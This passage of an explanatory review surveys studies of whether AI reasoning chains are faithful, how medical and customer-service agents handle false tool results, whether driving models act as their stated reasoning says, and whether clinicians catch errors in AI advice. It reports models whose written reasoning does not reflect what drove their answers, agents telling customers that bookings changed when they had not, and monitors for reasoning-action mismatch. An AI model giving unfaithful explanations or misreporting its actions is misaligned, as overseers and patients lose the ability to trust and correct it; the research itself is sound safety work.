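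The edits are the weak point of this design. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the false fact in the prompt rather than changing the model's weights. They checked the edits by testing whether each version of the model assigned a higher probability to its own explanation than to the other version's. The edits did well on this check for facts but failed it more than half the time for analogies, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on analogies is hard to trust. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead, all five measures in the table scored slightly below 0.5 on facts.

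Other researchers control how the chain is produced, so they know which chains were written to justify a given answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives a model the correct answer and asks for convincing steps that lead to it, then compares these chains with ones the same model writes when solving problems normally. It reports that faithfulness measures fail to detect unfaithful chains when models are wrong, which is a problem in medicine because wrong answers are the ones that most need an explanation.

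A later comparison in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* suggests that step unlearning, which Zaman and Srivastava did not test, measures something different from the filler test. Among chains that didn't mention a hint, Llama-3.2-3B had faithfulness rates of at least 50% under unlearning in every setting. Gemma 3 4B had lower rates under unlearning and higher ones under the filler test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, recommends reporting several measures together because each captures a different part of faithfulness. It also warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve its results on others.

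A medical version of the Berlin and London test could use two false drug labels, one requiring once-daily enoxaparin when clearance is below 30 mL/min and the other requiring it for everyone over 75. Under either label, the 80-year-old with poor kidneys would get 60 mg once daily. A useful measure would score the kidney explanation higher under the first label and the age explanation higher under the second.

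### Information flow and shared concepts

Jia and colleagues turned their conditions for a faithful chain into measures that do not need a planted hint. Two of them compare the model's normal answer with its answer when it cannot use part of the text:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big)$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

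As before, $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain and $A$ the answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. KL-DE measures how much the answer probabilities change when the model answers without seeing the prompt, so a high value suggests that information reached the answer without passing through the chain. KL-Nec measures how much they change when the model answers without seeing the chain, so a high value suggests that the model needed the chain.

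The researchers checked these measures by comparing two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the measures based on entropy and on the answer's sensitivity to each token. It scored as less faithful on KL-Nec, because hiding the chain changed its answers less.

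Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own, but Qwen may have both mentioned hints more often and needed its chain less. Acknowledging a hint mainly reflects completeness, whereas KL-Nec is meant to measure causal dependence, and Jia and colleagues themselves say that a chain can have one without the other. Two models are too few to settle which explanation is right, and the acknowledgement rates are also uncertain because different judges can disagree widely about what counts as acknowledging a hint.

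KL-DE can also mislead when a model is almost certain of its answer. In one experiment on repairing computer code, KL-DE depended so strongly on the model's certainty that it did not reliably show whether the model had bypassed its written reasoning. The sensitivity measure was much steadier. KL-DE could be unreliable for the same reason when a model gives a routine dose with near certainty.

The researchers also used these ideas to change how models learn. In one method, only the chain's tokens contribute directly to weight updates. After training on mathematics problems without hints, a model trained this way followed wrong hints about as often as one trained the standard way. However, its chains continued to reveal the hint, while the other model's chains did so less and less.

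Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for concepts that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it answers after a chain. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They then removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured the fall in the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$:

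$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \text{original activations}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \text{shared concepts removed})$$

Across five models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing the shared concepts lowered this probability far more than removing the same number of other active concepts. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Above-average overlap raised the chance of an above-average effect only from about 50% to 54%. A developer who found "kidney function" active in both runs would therefore still have to remove that concept to learn whether it affected the dose.

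The effect also varied by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, $\Delta p$ differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a developer could make the model seem more or less faithful by choosing the layer. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average across layers.

Some concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the chain. This is not necessarily a fault, because a model may use background concepts, such as the language or style of a question, that no reader would want explained. The method also tests only whether direct answers and answers after a chain rely on the same concepts, not whether the chain describes those concepts correctly.

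### Who can run these tests

The models in these studies have published weights. With a closed model, most of the methods are available only to the developer.

| Method | What the tester needs | Can an outsider use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Step unlearning | Weights that the tester can change | No |
| Causal mediation analysis | Raw chains to swap between prompts, and answer probabilities or many reruns | Only if the provider allows both |
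| Probes | Activations | No |
| Steering and concept removal | Activations that the tester can change | No |
| Attribution graphs | Weights, activations and trained transcoders | No |
| KL measures | Raw chains, answer probabilities and control over what the model can use | Only a rough version, by deleting text |
| Token sensitivity | Weights | No |
| False facts in the prompt | An ordinary user account | Yes, but testing a measure also requires whatever access that measure needs |

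Jia and colleagues suggest the KL measures as substitutes when the model's weights are unavailable, but an outsider cannot calculate these measures if the provider withholds the raw chain of thought.

If a hospital can turn off a closed model's built-in reasoning, it could ask the model to write out its steps in an ordinary reply and then copy them into a new prompt. It could estimate direct and indirect effects by running each combination many times. The result would apply only to the model with its built-in reasoning turned off, and the model could solve the case again from the new prompt.

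When the built-in reasoning is on, the hospital can still measure the total effect of the haematologist's note, but only the developer, or an assessor with the same access, could find out how much of that effect passed through the chain of thought.

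## False tool results and sensor readings in agents and vehicles

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns, using tools such as a record search or an ordering system. An error can enter its reasoning through a failed lookup, another model's message or a camera. In forced continuation, the patient's true record usually stays in the prompt, but an agent that looks up a creatinine level and receives a false value may have to open a second record to discover the error. Because the agent chooses what to look at next, it may never open that record.

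### Tool failures in patient records

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, planted six kinds of failure in the tools of agents working with simulated patient records. A tool could reject a request because its format had changed, fail temporarily, return old or incomplete results, return another patient's data, give a result that conflicted with another source, or time out without showing whether it had saved a change.

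Researchers tested nine model configurations, most of them small open models, on 255 tasks. A run succeeded only if the answer was correct, the record contained every required change, and nothing forbidden had changed. Models failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with a fault on tasks they had solved when no fault was present.

Unlike a corrupted sentence, a timeout requires the agent to decide whether to repeat an order. If it repeats one that the system had already saved, the patient may have two prescriptions, and if it does not repeat one that was lost, the patient has none. In 60 runs where the system had saved the first order, Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates with a simple rule to retry and five without it.

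Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard, software that sits between the agent and its tools. It checks that results belong to the right patient and come from a reliable source, and compares the record before and after an uncertain change. MedGuard raised success on the previously solved tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Explicit instructions on how to recover were less dependable on their own. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 54% of faulted runs without help, 51% with the instructions, and 72% with MedGuard.

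More completed tasks did not always mean safer records. For Phi-4-mini, MedGuard raised the number of runs that left the record in a forbidden state from 22 to 71 out of 202. When the record system was slow to display a saved change, all four models tested with MedGuard failed all 60 of their runs.

### When contrary evidence arrives

A failed run does not show whether the agent disregarded contrary evidence or never saw any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers say an agent relied on a false fact despite contrary evidence only if that evidence was visible before the agent first used the fact.

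Let $T_E$ be the moment when sufficient contrary evidence becomes visible and $T_S$ the moment when the agent first uses the fact in a message or tool call. The evidence is

- in time if $T_E < T_S$,
- late if $T_S < T_E < \infty$,
- absent if it never appears, written $T_E = \infty$.

Evidence counts against a false result only if it concerns the same item at the same stage, comes from a source at least as authoritative, and is unaffected by the fault. The agent must also have enough information to recognize the contradiction. To give every agent a fair chance to find the evidence, He and colleagues accepted a test case only after finding a normal sequence of tool calls that would reveal it in time.

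Their tasks come from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline and a shop. They used 30 cases for each of four faults:

| Fault | False information | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | A return flight that is too early | The outbound flight in the same tool result |
| PaySource | The wrong type of payment | The payment identifier in the same result |
| ItemOption | The wrong option for an ordered item | The product record, once the agent has matched it to the item |
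| WriteEffect | A success message for a booking change that the system never made | The unchanged booking, if the agent opens it again |

The five configurations were DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model faced a fault only on tasks it had first solved without one. This produced 1,191 runs with faults, including repeats. The main results use the first run of each case:

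| Fault | Evidence in time | Late | Absent | Runs that adopted the false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| WriteEffect | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption figure for ItemOption covers fewer runs because it leaves out control cases and runs that the researchers could not classify.

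In 101 of the WriteEffect runs, the agent treated the false success message as true, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. The agent never saw the unchanged booking in 57 of these runs, saw it only after first using the false fact in 27, and saw it before then in 17. The 101 runs show that false success messages spread easily, but only the last 17 show an agent relying on one despite timely evidence.

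That more serious failure occurred in 17 of the 57 runs with timely evidence, or 30%. All 84 runs without timely evidence adopted the false fact. He and colleagues treat such comparisons as descriptive, since the agents themselves determined which runs had the evidence. However, a separate experiment supports the view that checking matters. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the booking, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that adopted the false fact rose from 76 to all 115.

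The models failed in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false message in all 30 of its WriteEffect runs and never saw the unchanged booking. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the message only once. DeepSeek Flash saw it in time in 25 of 30 runs, but the published counts imply that it still adopted the message in 13 or 14 of those 25. Requiring the model to check the booking again might help V4 Pro a great deal, but it might help Flash less because Flash often had the evidence already.

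Visible evidence can also be easy to overlook. In all 149 ReturnDate runs, the agent adopted the false date, although the same tool result contained an outbound flight that made that date impossible. The rule establishes only that the agent had the evidence, and the agent may not have noticed the contradiction.

The agent's final message is a poor guide to this timing. In 26 of the 27 late WriteEffect runs, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim at the end, while in 14 of the 17 runs with timely evidence it still did. A tester who read only the final messages would think the agent had missed the evidence in those 14 runs. Dropping a claim also does not undo an action the agent has already taken.

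Finding the step at which the agent first relied on the false fact is difficult to automate, and the best automated method identified the exact step in only 51% of cases. Three human reviewers, working independently, agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.985) on whether evidence had arrived in time, and a fourth settled their disagreements. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) sets up a test of model judges by planting errors in records of medical agents' work. The errors include a tenfold dose and a report of an order that the agent never placed. Sixty harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, help show whether a judge flags any change, harmful or not.

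#### Illustration: a false laboratory value

The rule carries over to the enoxaparin case. Suppose an agent looks up the patient's creatinine and the tool returns 1.0, while the original laboratory report shows 2.0. These three runs are invented:

| What the agent does after receiving 1.0 | What the tester can say |
|---|---|
| Opens the report, then enters 1.0 in a dose calculator and orders 60 mg twice daily | It relied on the false value despite timely evidence |
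| Enters 1.0, orders 60 mg twice daily, then opens the report | It relied on the false value before the evidence arrived |
| Enters 1.0, orders 60 mg twice daily and never opens the report | It relied on the false value without checking |

The patient gets the same double dose in all three runs, but the remedies differ. A system that always fetches the original report before calculating a dose could prevent the second and third errors, but might not prevent the first. In the second run, the tester should also check whether the agent cancels the order. A report from last month showing 2.0 would not count as contrary evidence, because the patient's kidney function could have changed since.

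### Misleading suggestions in diagnostic conversations

When several agents work together, the false information may be advice from another agent. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated diagnostic conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the doctor, the patient, a specialist and the source of test results. Another copy of GPT-4.1, which knew the correct diagnosis, gave the doctor a right or wrong suggestion about the type of illness. The study calls these suggestions human interventions, although no person took part in the conversations.

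The suggestions came at "fault points", turns where the doctor's leading diagnosis had changed unusually sharply. In the main comparison, the doctor was right in 50% of cases without a suggestion, 56% after a correct suggestion and 60% after a correct suggestion with reasons. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy to 48%, with or without reasons.

The study's summary gives a larger gain of up to 40% and a loss of up to 6%. Both figures are misleading. The gain appears to come from a set of 25 difficult cases, where accuracy was 60% after three correct suggestions with reasons, against a stated baseline of 19%. But accuracy after three wrong suggestions was 36%, also well above that baseline. A 19% baseline is impossible with 25 cases, since each case is worth four percentage points. It matches 4 correct answers out of 21, the number of cases in another of the study's comparisons.

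Bad advice can do much more damage than the 6% loss in the summary suggests, though the samples showing this are small. In another set of 25 cases, a wrong suggestion during the patient interview cut accuracy from 60% (15 correct diagnoses) to 32% (8). Correct suggestions during both the interview and the specialist consultation raised accuracy to 76% (19).

The timing of suggestions may also matter. When they came at a fixed point in the conversation, accuracy was 25.4% with no suggestion, 28.8% when the suggested specialty was correct and 26.9% when it was wrong. The baseline was much lower than in the other tests, so the results are hard to compare and do not establish that fault points are especially vulnerable.

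A suggestion can also affect which evidence comes up in a conversation. In one case, after a suggestion that a baby might have an abdominal tumour, the doctor asked about lumps and bruising. It missed the constipation and other signs of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder present from birth, and gave the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the doctor ignored three suggestions of diabetes in a patient with rectal bleeding and a mass, probably because diabetes was such a poor fit.

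### Models that give reasons before steering

Some driving models write a reason before they choose a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and produces 64 points for the car to follow over about six seconds. NVIDIA reports that rewarding agreement between reasons and actions in further training improved that agreement by 37%. But a reason that agrees with the action may still be unfaithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter et al., 2026) found that better reasoning did not consistently come with better paths.

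*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 explanations and their paths from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they made claims about the scene that the images did not support. For 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The best automatic monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

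The monitors worked better when they were given the shape of the lane. In one case, the model wrote that it would nudge left, and the car did move left within its lane. But the road curved right, so the car ended up 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading, and a monitor without lane information wrongly reported a mismatch.

This problem may affect a result in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026). When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. The researchers judged the side by the sideways position of the path's last point, which could misclassify small movements on a bend.

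Even perfect agreement between reasoning and action would not show that the reasoning caused the action, because both could respond separately to the same images. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reasoning in a driving simulator. The model ORION usually acted as its reasoning stated. The text did influence the car, but not through its meaning. Replacing it with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened the planned path about twice as much as replacing it with a real explanation from a moment when ORION had braked.

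Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its reasoning. On an empty road, false reasoning about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The researchers then placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted into the model's reasoning the claim that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four runs, but always stopped when the claim was left out. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the same claim had no effect. There were very few runs, and the simulator's images were unlike the model's training data, which probably made it rely more on the text.

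Manalu and colleagues found a weaker effect with real driving footage. After they subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, rewriting the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, so 19% of its effect could still be large. On average, the rewritten decision moved the end of the path about two metres more than harmless rewording did, which could matter in traffic.

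They also removed objects from the images, such as a vehicle that the model had given as its reason for acting. The model's new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, but its new paths did not always follow them.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or extreme lighting to camera images of 1,996 scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's output with its output for the clean images. The paths differed by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it did not. By the study's formula, these figures combine the differences at all 64 points on the path. If the difference were the same at every point, it would be about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not.

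A changed explanation could therefore be a useful warning, although the link is only a correlation. The wording alone did not reveal the problem, because the model described a clear road just as confidently when the images were corrupted. Detecting a change also requires a clean image of the same scene, which a car driving through real fog does not have.

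## Whether clinicians who read the reasoning catch its errors

Unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, a doctor can usually read a model's reasoning before prescribing. Regulators count on this review as a safeguard, but it works only if clinicians notice wrong advice and overrule it.

### Rules that rely on a human reader

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees some decision-support software as a medical device. US law exempts software that meets four criteria:

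1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria but is not legally binding. FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs it needs, and describe its method, data and validation results in plain language. The output should also give the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and point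 out missing or unexpected values.

A program that advises on enoxaparin could meet all four criteria. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software recommends how to use a drug in line with its current label. If the screen shows the man's age, weight and creatinine, his clearance of 25 mL/min and the label's threshold of 30, a doctor can check the dose in a minute or two.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible. FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but its recommendations include neither a trial to show that clinicians catch wrong advice nor a test of whether a written explanation is faithful.

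FDA recognizes that people over-rely on suggestions from automated systems, a tendency called automation bias. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Urgency makes this worse, so FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA previously placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington expects the move to make little practical difference, and adds that FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

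Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption. This seems wise, since Afolabi and colleagues found that laypeople's trust in GPT-5's replies was almost unrelated to how accurate doctors rated the replies.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as triaging emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that need outside safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I, which included medical device law when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

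Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret or override the output, and stop the system. Neither article requires a written chain of thought.

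These duties do not apply yet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, reports that the European Parliament adopted amendments to the Act in June 2026. Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives Annex III systems another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, but leaves their oversight duties unchanged. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports that the date for AI in Annex I products is now 2 August 2028.

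Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, also relies on clinicians' review. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that since November 2026 Medicare's guidance has allowed AI to reconcile medication lists and draft prevention plans for annual wellness visits if a clinician reviews the results.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

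Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o or conventional references.

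Half the physicians received the model's advice unaltered. The researchers planted errors in the other half's advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group had received the errors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
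| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with no planted error. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in reasoning scores would be about 23 points on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

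A reader could have caught at least one of the planted errors from the case description. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case. Bihorac (2026) describes this example in *When you work with intelligent machines* and notes that the trial cannot show how much the AI course helped, because every participant took it.

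The trial compared sound advice with flawed advice, but not advice with a chain of thought with advice without it, so the results can't show whether the chain of thought made the errors more or less convincing.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians were also poor at detecting errors. In simulated encounters, they caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection did not improve when more was at stake. More experienced doctors might catch more, but seniority is not a dependable protection. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with specialists in which most physicians who made harmful decisions with a deliberately misleading model noticed nothing unusual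 about it.

The chance that bad advice leads to a bad decision depends on two things:

$$P(\text{bad decision from advice}) = P(\text{advice is wrong}) \times P(\text{clinician accepts it} \mid \text{advice is wrong})$$

Suppose a model gives 50 of 1,000 patients the wrong dose. A reader who caught 15.8% of these errors would miss about 42, while one who caught 90% would miss 5. Doctors could catch much more than 15.8% of enoxaparin errors, because they can check the dose against one label and one formula.

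The second probability also rises when the clinician and the model are prone to the same mistake. If an old creatinine of 1.0 appears at the top of the record and the current 2.0 is further down, both may use the old result. The clinician would then find the model's calculation reassuring. Seugling describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that similarly argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

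### Explanations that highlight part of an image

Some of the best-known evidence about explanations comes from image models, which do not write chains of thought. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians from 13 US states on cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Bihorac reports that showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

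Highlighting also added little when the AI was helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a map highlighting the image areas that influenced each prediction brought accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

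A written chain of reasoning might do better than a highlighted image, because it can give reasons that a clinician can check. A highlighted patch of lung shows where the model found something, but not how the model interpreted it. A doctor can compare a written statement such as "the creatinine is 1.0" with the patient's record.

### A trial that showed radiologists a chain

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether reading a model's chain of thought helps radiologists diagnose accurately. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three received output from GPT-4. Of those three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw five possible diagnoses with a short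 justification for each, and one saw a diagnosis with a chain of thought.

The chain group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than radiologists without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis. The second difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Part of the gain may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 wrote new output for each format, and its diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when the output included step-by-step reasoning and in 15 when it didn't. One extra correct diagnosis could raise a reader's accuracy by up to five percentage points.

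Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. The chain still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the chain had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with a chain, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with only a diagnosis. They note that this second check excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

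The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, not whether they caught errors. For the list, a match means that their diagnosis was the same as the first one listed.

| Model's output | Diagnosis only | List of five | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
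| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the model's chain of reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that chains help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but only the comparison with radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses supports this. The figures also come from very few cases, since GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in only four of the cases with a chain.

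Errors in the reasoning had no visible effect when the diagnosis was right. The radiologists agreed with 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, slightly more than when the explanation was sound. Some may have noticed the faulty step and agreed with the diagnosis for their own reasons. The study recorded only their final diagnoses, so how many noticed the error is unknown.

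The poor result for lists raises a concern about FDA's third criterion, under which the agency readily accepts a list of options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages readers from considering others. This is one study with an older model, but it is a reason to test a list before assuming that it encourages independent judgement.

The studies differ in what they showed clinicians, so their results are not interchangeable:

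| Study | What clinicians saw | Did it test the effect of a chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues' trial with 44 physicians | GPT-4o's advice, with or without planted errors | No |
| Junior clinicians checking GPT-4o | Medical information containing false statements | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Predictions, with or without highlighted X-ray areas | No |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Predictions, with or without a map of important image areas | No |
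| Spitzer and colleagues | A diagnosis, a list or a chain | Yes |

Spitzer and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write an explanation of about 190 words. A newer reasoning model's raw chain of thought can be many times longer, and a clinician may see only a summary of it.

### Whether a weaker reader can follow a stronger model

A clinician who reviews a capable model's reasoning may know less about the problem than the model does. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied a similar situation, using small language models as the readers. They collected 84,396 reasoning chains from 12 open reasoning models answering mathematics, science and law-school logic questions.

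They gave each small model the opening part of a correct chain, let it continue, and checked its answer. They repeated this with longer and longer openings, up to the whole chain. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the average accuracy over all these lengths:

$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} P(\text{small model is right} \mid \text{first } x\% \text{ of the chain})$$

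Here $X$ is the set of percentages tested. A high score means the chain helps a weaker reader well before the end. A chain that leaves out essential steps tends to score poorly, even if its final answer is right.

| Model that wrote the chains | Its own accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 | Rank for shortness, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
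| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |

According to the paper's summary, the highest-performing and most efficient models ranked lowest for transfer utility. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the four most accurate models, ranked first and third for transfer utility. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a modest negative correlation (−0.39). A hospital therefore can't assume that a more accurate model's reasoning will be either clearer or less clear.

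Long reasoning chains are a problem for human readers. OpenReasoning-32B's chains averaged 5,716 tokens, very roughly 4,000 words, which would take a doctor more than a quarter of an hour to read. Gemma-3-12B's averaged 686 tokens, but the model ranked seventh for transfer utility. The rankings stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so differences in length do not fully explain them.

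The main test measures whether a reader can use a correct chain, which is easier than finding an error in a wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues also examined small models as checkers and found that transfer utility gave some indication of how well these models could verify chains in mathematics and logic, but less when a chain depended mainly on facts. In the enoxaparin case, a reader can follow the Cockcroft–Gault calculation step by step, but has to know or look up the label's threshold to notice if the chain misstates it.

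Unlike small language models, doctors also have clinical training and can examine the patient, but they get tired and have other patients waiting. The study is a reason to test reasoning chains with their intended readers, but it cannot replace that test.

### Reasons to show the reasoning anyway

Written reasoning can still expose a mistake that isn't visible in the answer alone. "60 mg twice daily" is a normal enoxaparin dose, but a doctor who reads "creatinine 1.0" in the reasoning and remembers that the patient's result was 2.0 can see that the model used the wrong value.

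Checking a conclusion drawn from several studies takes longer than checking a creatinine value. Ashoo divides the check into three parts: whether the sources exist and contain what the model claims, whether the model interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A physician may have to rebuild the whole argument to do the last two, and Ashoo asks how much work the AI has then saved. Showing the reasoning is therefore most useful when it takes much less time to check than to produce.

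Stored chains can also help a hospital investigate incidents. If several patients with poor kidney function received too much enoxaparin, investigators could search the chains for misread creatinine values. Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and stored chains could add detail to those logs. But a chain may omit whatever influenced the dose, so the hospital should also keep the patient's record as the model received it.

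Teaching is another possible use, although the evidence favours asking students for their reasoning over giving them the model's. Bihorac describes a study of fourth-year medical students in China in which one AI tool gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their thinking. A week after losing access to the tools, the students diagnosed one difficult case without help.

| Help available at the start | Correct diagnosis a week later |
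|---|---|
| AI that asked for their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

The researchers randomly assigned 496 students but analyzed results from only 389, and a single case is a narrow test of learning. The study also did not isolate the effect of reading a model's reasoning. A teacher could combine the two approaches by asking students to work out the enoxaparin dose and then find the error in a model's reasoning.

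### Designs that might help

Software could draw attention to the facts that a clinician can check most easily. For the 80-year-old, it might put the creatinine the model used next to the latest laboratory result and highlight any difference. FDA similarly recommends that developers put the most decision-relevant information first and point out unexpected values. But none of the trials described here tested this design, and the results with highlighted X-rays suggest that highlighting alone may not help. However, a highlighted area of lung still needs interpretation, whereas a doctor can see the contradiction when 1.0 appears next to 2.0.

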